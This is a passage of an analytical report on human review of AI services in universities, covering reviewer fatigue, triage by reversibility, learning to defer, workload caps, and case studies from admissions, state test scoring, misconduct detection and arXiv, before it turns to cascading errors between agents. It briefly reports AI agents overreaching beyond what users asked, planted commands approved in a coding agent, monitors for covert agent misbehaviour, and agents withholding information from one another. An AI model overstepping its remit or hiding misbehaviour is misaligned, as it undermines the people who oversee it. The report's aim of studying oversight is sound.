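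The decline Turan assumes is also very steep. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a 1997 study in which mammogram readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That averages about an eighth of a percentage point per case, compared with Turan's two points. In the much larger English screening study, detection did not fall over 200 cases. But the model is too optimistic about fresh reviewers, because it assumes they make no mistakes. Most testers who saw a planted command in Claude Code approved it even near the start of a session.

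Turan's other main finding is that reviewers disagree about what is risky. Three reviewers labelled all 125 actions, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Kappa is the raters' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance would give 40% agreement and the raters reach 70%, kappa is 0.5.

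But the three reviewers were AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan had given them different attitudes to risk, which caused some of the disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how much three admissions officers would differ.

All the results come from the same 125 coding actions, which Turan deliberately weighted towards hard cases and labelled alone, so no university should expect 42% of its bad marks to get through. A university can still learn from the model that a reviewer's reliability depends partly on what else the institution has sent them that day, and that it should measure reviewers' capacity. Turan limits the argument to subjective judgements whose results come late, and marking and admissions fit that description fairly well.

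### Sorting cases by harm and reversibility

The obvious remedy is to choose which items people see. Reid and colleagues recommend using automated rules for low-risk, easily reversed actions and having people review any that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain, or that have effects outside the organisation.

In the example, the university might find that 600 of the 6,000 weekly items could seriously harm someone or would be hard to undo, such as a final mark or a cancelled registration. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each of these, which takes 100 hours. Another 900 are moderately important and get the usual four minutes, which takes 60 hours. The remaining 4,500 are routine, and reviewers check a random 150, which takes 10 hours. The total is 170 of the 200 available hours, which leaves 30 spare for a bad week, and the serious cases get two and a half times as much review time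 as in the original plan.

Software practitioners seem to think about agents in similar terms. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that they cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. In a university, though, errors can be harder to reverse than they look. A department can correct a wrong mark quite easily, but only if somebody notices it, so it would be safer to class such an error as irreversible.

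Sorting actions by what they do is also likely to be more consistent than sorting them by how risky they feel. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labelled 120 software tools by their consequences, such as deleting, sending or spending. Their agreement was about 0.88 on scales similar to kappa, far above the 0.52 for Turan's personas on risk. The items and the raters differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. A language model then labelled 100 of the tools, and matched the people's main label 90% of the time but their full set of labels only 69% of the time. A university whose services take only a few dozen kinds of action could have staff label them instead.

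Yan's main experiment suggests that cutting the number of approval requests may not improve oversight. It put 113 people without software backgrounds in charge of an AI agent for a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or block every action. Another first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four consequences, and the software asked them only when a rule required it. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group's block rate for overreaching actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

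People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put those decisions off until later. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not contradict the case for lighter loads. But it does show that seeing fewer requests doesn't automatically make people more selective, and that a rule to "ask a person" saves that person no work.

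Accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an AI service needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 6,000 items a week at four minutes each, that difference would be about 38 hours of review, or the work of nearly two of the ten reviewers. Suppliers advertise accuracy, but a university would do better to ask how much of a system's work people must review to reach a given reliability target.

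Sorting also has a legal limit in Britain, because spot-checks do not count as meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. If a university checks only a sample of one type of decision about students, the law will probably treat those decisions as automated.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied the same choice for decades. In early work, a model declined to answer when it was unsure and passed the case to a person. Learning to defer, which dates from 2018, also accounts for the chance that the person is wrong. The system estimates how likely the model and the person each are to get a case right, and gives the case to whichever has the better chance. For example, if the grading service is only 60% sure of a mark for a chemistry answer, and the available marker is a historian who would be right half the time, escalating the answer makes a wrong mark more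 likely.

Applying this rule case by case overloads good reviewers. If one lecturer is better than the service and all colleagues at everything, the rule sends that lecturer every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with DeCCaF, a method designed for fraud detection. One model estimates whether a bank account application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A program then allocates a whole batch of applications at once, without exceeding any analyst's limit. These limits can change daily, for example when someone has a day off. The method also weights mistakes by severity, because missing a fraud and turning away an honest customer are not equally bad. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the weighted total of errors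 by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

DeCCaF treats an analyst as equally reliable all day. FALCON, a method by Zhang and colleagues, instead assumes that people warm up and then tire, and Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from it. FALCON counts the cases a person has handled and uses both that count and the case itself to decide who should judge the case. On four sets of images, it scored roughly one to three points higher than the best alternative on a measure that combines accuracy at different levels of human involvement. The reviewers were again simulated, and when they hardly tired, dividing the work between person and machine brought little benefit. The case for such methods therefore depends on how much real reviewers tire.

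*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) provides slightly more realistic evidence. In records from an image-labelling project, the researchers found nine annotators who had passed the project's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. Their system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over time and tracks whether recent answers were right. In replays of the annotators' actual answers, it raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 0.8 to 3.8 points for three annotators, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

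A university would struggle to copy this directly, because it rarely learns whether a mark was right. But Mou and colleagues find that most of the benefit remains without feedback when people follow their usual pattern, so even a crude rule like keeping hard cases for the start of a shift might capture part of it. They warn that a system that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered unless it still sends one occasionally. They also warn that managers could use a running record of each person's accuracy to monitor staff, and want its use restricted to allocating cases.

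When a reviewer is weak, all these methods give the machine more of the work. That makes sense if accuracy is the only goal. But a university that has promised human judgement on a dismissal cannot hand the case to the software because its reviewers are tired by late afternoon, and must wait until someone is rested.

### Limits on load, and slower services

For decisions that people have to make, the university can cap reviewers' workload instead. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable number of reviews per reviewer for each risk level and period. The organisation then tracks how long items have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they override the AI. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the services, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

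This reverses the usual arrangement, in which services run at full speed and people have to keep up. In the example, if only 3,000 items a week can get a proper review, the grading service stops producing drafts for the week once its share of the 3,000 is in the queue. Students would wait longer for feedback, and many would complain. But the delay would be visible, so the head of department could decide whether to pay for more markers. Nobody has to make that decision when reviewers keep up by quietly halving their reading time.

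Some items cannot wait. A message from a student in distress needs an answer the same day, and an admissions round has a closing date. A cap therefore works only together with sorting by urgency, so that a backlog of fee questions doesn't delay urgent cases.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for enforcing legal limits on AI agents through software, sets the rate of escalation in advance. A flood of escalations then either narrows what the agent may do or brings in a second approver. Narrowing is the better response to overload, because a second approver doubles the demand for reviewers when they have the least time, though it may suit a few grave decisions. The proposal also records every approval against a named person but, by its own account, cannot control the quality of that person's judgement.

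No formula can supply the cap. The four minutes, the 300 cases and Turan's capacities are all invented figures. Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under an ordinary load. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten with time to spare but five in ten in a normal week, the load is too high, even if they are content with it.

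### The cases nobody reviews

Sorting relies on the software, or whoever wrote its rules, to recognise a dangerous case, and critics can fairly say that the worst mistakes are unexpected. A chatbot that misreads a student's message about a bereavement as a routine question about deadlines will rate its own reply as low-risk. Turan's results support the critics. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too, and a stronger language model improved its scores only modestly.

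Rules based on the type of action are less exposed to this, because a cancelled registration goes to a person however confident the service is. For everything else, the university can add a random sample, so that every routine item has some chance of review whatever its risk score. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 4,500 routine items in the example is wrong. Reviewers who check 150 at random will probably find one or two of the 45 errors. This helps very few students, but over several weeks it lets the university estimate the error rate among routine items, which it cannot learn from the risk scores. If the errors in one type of item turn out to be serious, the university moves that type up a level.

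The second complaint is that it is unfair for a person to read one student's work while software alone handles another's, when both pay the same fees. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) answers that reviewing everything "preserves the appearance of equal scrutiny" while leaving less scrutiny for each case. It cites a 2025 experiment on catching covert misbehaviour by AI agents, in which targeted escalation raised detection by about 15% over blanket oversight when both wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. That was a single comparison in a very different setting, but giving every case an equal two minutes does mean that a scholarship decision gets the same attention as a question about parking.

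This is a good answer when the university sorts by what is at stake, because a person then reviews every case in which a student's registration is about to change. It is weaker when the service selects the cases that look unusual. If a grading service escalates unconventional essays, students who write conventionally are graded only by machine. The service may also make high-confidence errors more often for one group of students, and that confidence would keep their work out of the review queue. A random sample gives all students in the routine group the same chance of review and lets the university compare error rates between groups, but it does not treat them the same as students whose cases were escalated. Students in the routine group therefore need to know that no person reviewed their work, and to have an easy way to ask for a human review.

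### What experienced users do instead of approving

Programmers who use agents heavily have moved away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code data up to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of its work), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

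Anthropic takes this as a change of strategy, from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the change less weight, saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Experienced users interrupt at nearly twice the rate of new users, but they still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data do not show whether people stopped the agent at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve more actions partly because the product's default settings require it. Anthropic, which sells agents, concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action.

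The study also offers some support for sorting by reversibility. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where an earlier version of a file is usually easy to restore. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. University services message students all day, so their share of irreversible actions would be far higher.

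Watching and interrupting works for programmers because an agent's work unfolds over many steps and they can test the result. Anthropic expects the shift to this kind of supervision to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it. An adviser could supervise this way while an agent rearranges fifty timetables over an afternoon. But a draft mark arrives all at once, and a lecturer still has to read the essay to check it.

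## What has human review achieved in admissions, grading, support and research?

Virginia Tech's admissions office has a person and an AI model each score every application essay, rather than having the person check the AI's score. Another person reads the essay only if the two scores disagree. Other institutions have relied on sampling, appeals or investigations, and some have published enough to show which errors people caught.

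### Admissions at Virginia Tech

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Previously, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* on its 2025–26 admissions process, one person and one AI model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff still make every final decision.

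The university received a record 57,622 applications for fall 2025, for about 7,000 places. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* that even 200 readers struggled to keep up, and that the university expected the new process to bring decisions forward by a month. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment management, estimated that it would save at least 8,000 hours. The applications contained about 230,000 essays, and a reader takes two minutes on average, so removing one reader per essay saves about 7,700 hours, or 38 for each of the 200 readers. If the stricter threshold sent another 10% of essays to a second person, the saving would fall by about 770 hours.

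Readers who score essays without seeing the model's score avoid the anchoring and automation bias that come with approving a visible one. If an essay deserves a 9 and the model gives it a 5, a reader who has not seen the 5 will probably give it something close to 9, and the gap triggers a review by a second person without anyone having to object. Comparing the scores can also expose inattentive readers. Someone who has stopped paying attention and gives every essay a 7 will disagree with the model on the best and worst essays, whereas an approval rate would not reveal the inattention.

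These benefits depend on readers not seeing the model's score before they give their own. The FAQs don't specify the order, but they describe the model's role as confirming the reader's score, which suggests that the reader scores first.

Lowering the threshold from four points to two is a smaller change than it looks, because a model trained on many past essays probably scores close to a typical reader, while a second human reader has their own quirks. If readers' scores vary around the typical score with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two independent readers has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, or about 1.4*s*. The difference between one reader and a model that always gives the typical score has a standard deviation of *s*. A four-point gap between two readers is therefore about as unusual as a 2.8-point gap between a reader and the model. More than half of the reduction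 offsets the model's consistency, and the rest makes the new rule stricter than the old one.

The design misses essays that the person and the model misjudge in the same way. Gecker reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If earlier readers undervalued plain writing, the model may have learned to undervalue it too, and a current reader with the same taste will agree with it. Suppose the reader and the model each misjudge 5% of essays. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge about 580 of the 230,000 essays (0.25%). If their mistakes coincide completely, both will misjudge the same 11,500 or so, and comparing the scores will reveal none of them. Shared mistakes are hard to rule out when the model has learned from people like the reader.

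Studies of agreement between AI and human raters cannot show whether the scores are fair, because a model that had copied all of the raters' prejudices would also agree with them closely. *Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), from the business-school accreditor AACSB, reports a comparison of AI and human scores in five disciplines. The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as heavily as a 3 against a 4. In all five disciplines, the AI agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, or better. This is a good argument for letting a model replace one of two readers.

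When Virginia Tech announced the change, it said that its researchers would monitor the model closely and that it would continue to evaluate outcomes. No results from the first cycle appear to be public. The most useful results would be how often the scores differed by more than two points, which score the second reader tended to support, and whether either varied between groups of applicants.

Other admissions offices are trying systems that give reviewers different material. Stony Brook University is testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters, meant to highlight facts such as a serious illness or a parent's death. An officer who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. At the California Institute of Technology, an AI chatbot interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted, and faculty members review the recording. They can judge the applicant's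 own answers, which is much closer to Virginia Tech's approach.

### Grading and rescoring in Texas

Texas provides far larger numbers, although they come from schools. Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has given most written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) their first score. The engine learns from answers that people have already scored, and state officials distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT.

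People then score about a quarter of the answers. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, states that about 10% of answers go to people at random. The engine also sends them answers with unusual features and those where it has the least confidence in its score. According to Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores. Human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final.

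The technical report contains a rare measurement of escalation. The engine performed poorly on the answers it had marked as low-confidence, so it was escalating answers it had trouble scoring accurately. However, some answers never reach a person, such as essays with fewer than nine words, which automatically get a zero.

A Texas school district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. Menchaca (2026) reports in the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that districts made 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 the next year and 64,489 in spring 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the latest reviews. Computers had first graded 58% of these and people 42%.

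People score only about a quarter of the answers, so reviewers raised human scores at about twice the rate of computer scores. Critics of computer grading could cite the 58% and its defenders could cite these rates, but neither is enough to tell whether people or computers make more mistakes.

The districts choose which scores to contest. They have a financial reason to be selective, because a district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes the Tribune's reporting. They also have more to gain from contesting the score of a student just below a pass mark than that of a student in the middle of a band. Menchaca's split covers only the scores that rose, so comparing success rates would also require the number of contested scores from each grader.

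The answers that people score are also harder on average, so equally accurate graders can have very different error rates. Suppose the engine and the people each misjudge 2% of easy answers and 20% of hard ones. Of 1,000 answers, the engine scores 750 easy ones and makes 15 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. People score the other 100 easy answers and all 150 hard ones and make 32 mistakes, an error rate of 12.8%. Their rate is more than six times the engine's, although they are just as accurate on each kind of answer.

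A rescore is one more person's opinion, so a borderline essay may gain a point because the second scorer is more generous. Districts would also naturally contest the scores where the first scorer was strict. The random tenth gives a fairer comparison because nobody chose those answers for being difficult or disappointing. In that sample, every question in spring 2024 met the agency's criteria for agreement between the engine and human scorers. To learn whether the engine or the human scorer was right when they disagreed, the agency would need experts to judge the disputed answers without knowing which score came from the engine.

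Rescoring has corrected thousands of results, but it helps only students whose districts ask for it. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% came back with a higher score. North East, another Texas district, reviewed its students' scores and decided that requests would not help. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, says requests have risen because more people know how the state scores the tests and that they have the right to challenge the result. The 2024 figure of 2,758 may therefore have reflected how few districts knew about rescoring.

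More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, and reviews changed the scores on fewer than 0.5% of their open-ended answers, according to *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a Tribune report republished by San Angelo LIVE!. The scoring engine's error rate could be higher, because districts never contested most answers.

The state's annual check of the tests, which nobody had to request, found more scores to correct. The state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students for very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase. Content experts rescored these answers, as Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, and the corrections affected about 1.7% of the 1.6 million exams reviewed. The automated engine had graded none of these answers, which shows that checks would still be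 needed without it.

The state defends the engine mainly on cost and speed. An agency spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Some of those savings could pay for more sampling, which would also benefit students in districts that never appeal.

### The scoring fault in Massachusetts

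An AI system scores the essays in Massachusetts's state school tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), and people then score 10% of them for comparison. This check was already in place in 2025 when a technical fault gave about 1,400 essays the wrong scores. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) describes how the fault was discovered.

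A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that students' scores did not fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three essays. She found one score off by one point and another off by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. The state's education department then had its testing contractor, Cognia, investigate and rescore the affected essays.

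The teacher was acting within the system. Each year the department sends preliminary results to districts, where staff know the students' work, and gives them time to report problems. It corrected this one by early August, before families usually receive full reports.

It is less clear why the human sample did not expose the fault first. The errors affected 1,400 of about 750,000 essays. A random 10% sample would contain 75,000 essays, including about 140 affected ones, so it is very unlikely to have missed them all. But 140 in 75,000 is fewer than one in 500. People and AI systems ordinarily disagree on many more essays than that, so the errors would hardly change an average measure of agreement.

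Crocker-Roberge suggested that having a person score one essay in ten, with AI alone scoring the rest, may not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would find more of the wrong scores, but they would still be a tiny share of the sample. Investigating every large gap between the AI and human scores would probably help more. A rule like Virginia Tech's would send an essay with a zero from the AI and a six from a person to another person, even if the other 74,999 essays in the sample raised no concern.

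### Misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had people review cheating accusations, but the accusations affected students before the reviewers had finished. Many cases involved the AI indicator in Turnitin, a plagiarism program. The indicator estimates how much of a text AI has written. Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

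A quarter of 6,000 would be about 1,500 dismissed cases, or fewer if ACU is right about the total. This does not give the detector's error rate, because lecturers decide which flagged essays to refer and some referrals have nothing to do with AI. Investigators may also dismiss a case for lack of proof, or uphold a false accusation because the student cannot disprove it.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. ACU said that about half of the breaches it confirmed involved AI. If 90% of referrals concerned AI, at most 10% concerned something else, so even if the university confirmed all of those, confirmed breaches could make up no more than about 20% of referrals. Another quarter were dismissed, so more than half must have ended in some other way or remained open. ACU's objection to the reported figures may explain the mismatch, but without a full account of outcomes, nobody outside the university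 can tell how well its review worked.

In an August 2024 staff notice, ACU (2024) reminded lecturers that the indicator could not be the only evidence for an allegation and that the integrity team would dismiss cases that relied on it alone. The university told Bergin that it had dismissed such cases immediately. But emails and documents that Bergin's colleagues obtained suggest that it regularly relied on the indicator's report alone. When a paramedic student whose report attributed 84% of an essay to AI asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting.

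Even a correct final decision could come too late. ACU took six months to clear a nursing student, and during that time her transcript showed "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate position. The university could count the case as a success for human review because a person rejected the false accusation, but the review would have worked better if someone had examined the evidence before the accusation affected her record.

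The delays are an example of oversight saturation. The university told one student in a letter that ten weeks was within the time allowed for issuing an infringement, and cited the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. A detector can flag hundreds of essays in an afternoon, while each disputed case may take weeks of correspondence. Students also told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence to staff who knew little about their degrees, so reviewers were short of relevant expertise as well as time.

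ACU (2025) announced a pilot that turned off the AI indicator, the source of the flags, from 17 March 2025. Bergin reports that the university abandoned the tool after finding it ineffective. ACU's documents show that it had known about problems for more than a year. The university says it no longer asks students for notes and search histories to rule out AI use, and that it has sped up its investigations. Lecturers can still report suspected AI use, but they must supply their own evidence.

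### Student support and the cases a chatbot keeps

An advising chatbot is harder to check than an essay scorer, because usually nobody produces a second answer to compare with the chatbot's. A student who receives the wrong deadline has no reason to complain until the deadline has passed, and may then assume they misread it. Students ask the chatbot because they do not know the answer, so few can do what the Lowell teacher did.

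Advisers see the cases that a chatbot escalates needlessly, but not the ones it should have escalated but didn't. These missed cases count as conversations completed without staff, so the share of such conversations is a misleading measure of success.

Staff can check the cases an AI service did not escalate by reading a random sample of them, as in Texas. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations in a term and escalates 500, of which advisers judge that 400 needed a person. Staff then read a random 300 of the other 9,500 and find six that should also have gone to an adviser. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 190 missed cases among the 9,500. The chatbot therefore escalated about 400 of the 590 conversations that needed a person, or 68%. This estimate is rough, because finding a few more or fewer missed cases in the sample would change it a great deal, but advisers could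 not have made it from the escalated conversations alone.

Sampling at the end of term comes too late for urgent cases. Students in distress need a way to reach a person that doesn't depend on the chatbot referring them.

### Research papers and the arXiv cap

In research, reviewers have started to limit how many papers they accept. Researchers post papers on arXiv, usually before peer review, and its moderators check submissions before they appear. arXiv announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that each submitter could post no more than two papers a month from October 1, 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI.

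The cap is crude because it delays a careful researcher with three good papers but not someone with two weak ones. However, arXiv can apply it before anyone reads the papers, whereas a limit based on quality would require reviews, which are in short supply.

Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. That is about 4% more than in September. A limit on each person does not stop more people from submitting, or stop those who used to post one paper a month from posting two. Submissions might have risen further without the cap, so one month's total is not enough to tell whether it helped.

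A university can slow its own AI services, but not the AI tools that staff use on their own to write grant applications. For those applications, its research office, like arXiv, can only limit what it agrees to check.

### What revealed the errors

| Case | Planned human check | What brought problems to light |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech essays | A person scores every essay alongside the AI model | Large gaps between scores, by design; no results published |
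| Texas written answers | People score about a quarter | Districts' requests for rescoring |
| Texas short typed answers | Experts review scores each year | The review itself |
| Massachusetts essays | People score a tenth | A teacher who compared scores with essays |
| ACU misconduct cases | Staff investigate referrals | Investigations, and students who contested the accusations |
| arXiv submissions | Moderators check papers | Moderators' experience and the rising volume |

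Routine reviewers found the errors in the Texas annual check, where experts had a defined set of answers to rescore. In Massachusetts, and in Texas's contested essays, people outside the scoring operation found errors that routine checks had missed. They could do this because the school could see both the work and the score and had a reason to care about the result. Rejected university applicants don't have their essay scores, and most have no way to challenge them, so an admissions office cannot expect appeals to reveal its essay scorer's errors.

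Outcome data played a smaller part. In Texas, a jump in zeros on writing questions drew criticism after the first round of computer grading. State officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam. The jump was a good reason to investigate, but someone still had to reread the essays to find out whether the zeros were wrong.

Each of these errors came from a single scoring process or detector, so whoever noticed a wrong result knew where to look for its cause.

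## How can AI services that each work well cause harm together?

When AI services use one another's results, a mistake can do its harm several offices away from where it began. The places where this can happen multiply faster than the services do. Each of *n* services could exchange data with *n* − 1 others, and adding these up counts every pair twice, so:

possible pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Five services have 10 possible pairs, 10 services have 45, and 20 have 190. A university that goes from 10 services to 20 may double its approval gates, but it has more than four times as many pairs to think about.

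Few universities connect all their services, so most of these pairs exchange nothing. But connections are easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that one writes and another reads. If ten services all read and write the student record, any two can affect each other through it, which makes 45 pairs. A diagram of the university's systems would show only ten lines, one from each service to the record.

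A few connections are enough to cause harm. The invented case below has four services and three handoffs.

### How a wrong flag costs a student her grant

Nora, a second-year student, is taking 15 credits and needs 12 to count as full-time. In week 5, a detector wrongly flags her history essay as AI-written. A teaching assistant refers the essay to the integrity office, and her student record then shows the mark as withheld.

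An early-alert model, which predicts who is likely to fail or drop out, finds no mark for Nora on a major assignment. In past years a missing mark usually meant that the student had stopped working, so the model raises her risk score from 20 to 70 out of 100. A student-success officer approves a message inviting her to talk to the advising chatbot.

The chatbot receives the score and suggests a lighter course load. Nora is already worried about the accusation and asks to drop a four-credit chemistry course. An adviser approves the change, which leaves her with 11 credits. The aid system then no longer counts her as full-time and cuts her grant, and an aid officer confirms the cut.

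In week 9, the integrity office clears Nora and her history mark appears. By then she can no longer add a course, and the grant stays cut.

| Reviewer | What the screen shows | Why approval looks reasonable | What the screen leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant | A high AI score and highlighted passages | A referral only starts an inquiry | The early-alert model's use of withheld marks |
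| Student-success officer | A risk score of 70 and a missing mark | A friendly message can do little harm | The reason the mark is missing |
| Adviser | Nora's own request and her risk score | A struggling student wants fewer courses | The accusation and the grant rules |
| Aid officer | 11 credits and a 12-credit minimum | The rule plainly applies | Everything that led to the dropped course |

These reviewers are neither tired nor careless. An adviser who had an hour for the case instead of four minutes would still see the same information on the screen. The teaching assistant is the only one who sees the essay, and is right to send a doubtful case to the people who investigate such cases.

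The university's statistics would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the detector checks 20,000 honest essays and wrongly flags 1%, or 200, each by a different student. The early-alert model raises an alarm about 50 of those students, ten of them drop a course, and five fall below full-time and lose their grants. The detector is still right about 99% of honest essays, the chatbot's advice is popular, and the aid system applies its rule perfectly. Five lost grants among thousands are too few for any office to notice.

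### Misread handoffs

Reid and colleagues describe several ways in which a handoff can go wrong. The sender may pass on something false, the receiver may misinterpret something true, or the sender may leave out a detail that the receiver then guesses. The early-alert model made the second kind of error when it misinterpreted the accurate information that Nora's essay had no mark.

In their example of an omission, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. A booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most travellers are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

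In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often such failures occur in teams of language-model agents. They first sorted the failures in 150 records into 14 types, on which expert annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). They then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven systems, covering coding, mathematics and general tasks. About a third of the failures were in coordination, such as withholding information or not asking when an instruction was unclear. The others came from the design of the system or from poor checking of the result.

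This is a third of failures, not a third of tasks. The agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the share may have changed. They mostly wrote to each other in ordinary prose, which is easier to misunderstand than a number in a database.

A database does not remove the problem, though. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the sender and the receiver. They raise this for agents from different organisations, but they count a division or a single team as an organisation, so a registry and an aid office would qualify. In Nora's record, an empty mark field could mean that she never submitted the essay, that nobody has marked it yet, or that someone is withholding the mark.

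### Cascading errors

After that first misreading, every later service accepts the result and builds on it. The consequences of this kind of cascading error often widen at each step. A doubt about one essay leads to a doubt about a student's commitment, then a change to her degree plan, then a loss of money.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced mistakes through a chain of three language models. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw that answer and worked on the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight arrangements of three models on 673 questions about programming, logic and school-exam subjects. Each question had a known answer, so Barrak could see which stage introduced a mistake and whether a later stage corrected it.

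The planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. On the exam questions, it ranged from 7% for the best planner to 40% for the worst. Across all 5,384 runs, the planners gave about 900 wrong answers and the chains ended with about 690, a net reduction of nearly a quarter. When the worst planner handled the exam questions, later stages cut the number of wrong answers from 213 to about 84. Reid and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic when they cite the experiment as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors.

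In Barrak's chains, the executor and critic both had access to the original question, so a strong model could solve it again from scratch. Nora's aid system never receives her essay and could not judge it if it did. A chain of university services will therefore probably correct fewer of its mistakes than Barrak's chains did. If several of the services use the same language model, they may also miss the same mistakes.

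A larger study supports the view that failure to correct a mistake matters more than the mistake itself. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 discussions in which several language models exchanged views over more than one round and settled on a wrong answer. They compared these with 500 discussions that ended correctly. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of the discussions in each group, and 91% of the successful discussions contained at least one error of any type. But the models failed to recover from a problem in 94% of the failed discussions, compared with 37% of the successful ones. They held on to a wrong view of the question in 60% of the failed discussions and 8% of the successful ones.

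Part of this result is true by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from whatever misled it. The labelling process hid the outcomes, which reduces the problem, but a full record often reveals the outcome.

Pitre and colleagues also made a comparison that is more useful to a university. When they let the agents look up documents, the failure rate on two sets of questions fell from about 75% to 36%. The equivalent in Nora's case would have been to show the student-success officer and the adviser why her mark was missing. Either could then have stopped the chain, without any improvement to the four services.

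### Drift from the facts

A false belief can also enter the files and memories that several agents share, and persist there. AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, gave agents from different companies their own computers and a shared group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written.

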